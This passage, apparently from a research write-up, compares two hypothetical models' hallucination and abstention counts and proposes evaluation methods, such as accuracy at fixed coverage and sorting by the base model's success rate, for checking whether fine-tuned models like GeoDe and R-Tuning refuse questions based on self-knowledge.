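| Famous, unknown (40) | 40 | 8 |
| Obscure, known (40) | 0 | 32 |
| Obscure, unknown (160) | 0 | 32 |

Both models give 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and both have a combined F1 of 80. They would tie on any dataset with the same proportions. The difference is visible in the rows, where the fame model makes up answers to all 40 unknown questions about famous subjects and the retrieval model to only 8.

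Accuracy at fixed coverage compares models that answer the same share of questions. Researchers can rank the questions by the probability a model assigns to "I don't know", then count its correct answers among, for example, the half with the lowest probability. This would show whether GeoDe's gains on SciQ come from better judgement or a looser cut-off. It wouldn't separate the retrieval model and the fame model on the full set of questions, since both are 80% accurate at 50% coverage, but it would on the 200 obscure questions alone. The retrieval model answers 64 of these and gets half of the 64 right. If the fame model had to answer 64, it would have no basis for choosing which ones and would get about 20% right.

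Sorting questions by difficulty adds a similar check. If about half of a group of other models can answer a question, its general difficulty is a poor predictor of whether this model can. If the model's refusals still match its own failures on such questions, it is using information specific to itself.

Researchers testing models trained on easy examples should also sort the test questions by how often the original model answered them correctly in ten attempts. GeoDe and R-Tuning-01 include few training questions that the original model got right four to six times, so refusal rates on test questions in that range would show where the fine-tuned model puts its cut-off. If refusals fall steadily as the success rate rises, even among questions about equally famous subjects, the model has extended what it learned from clear cases to borderline ones.
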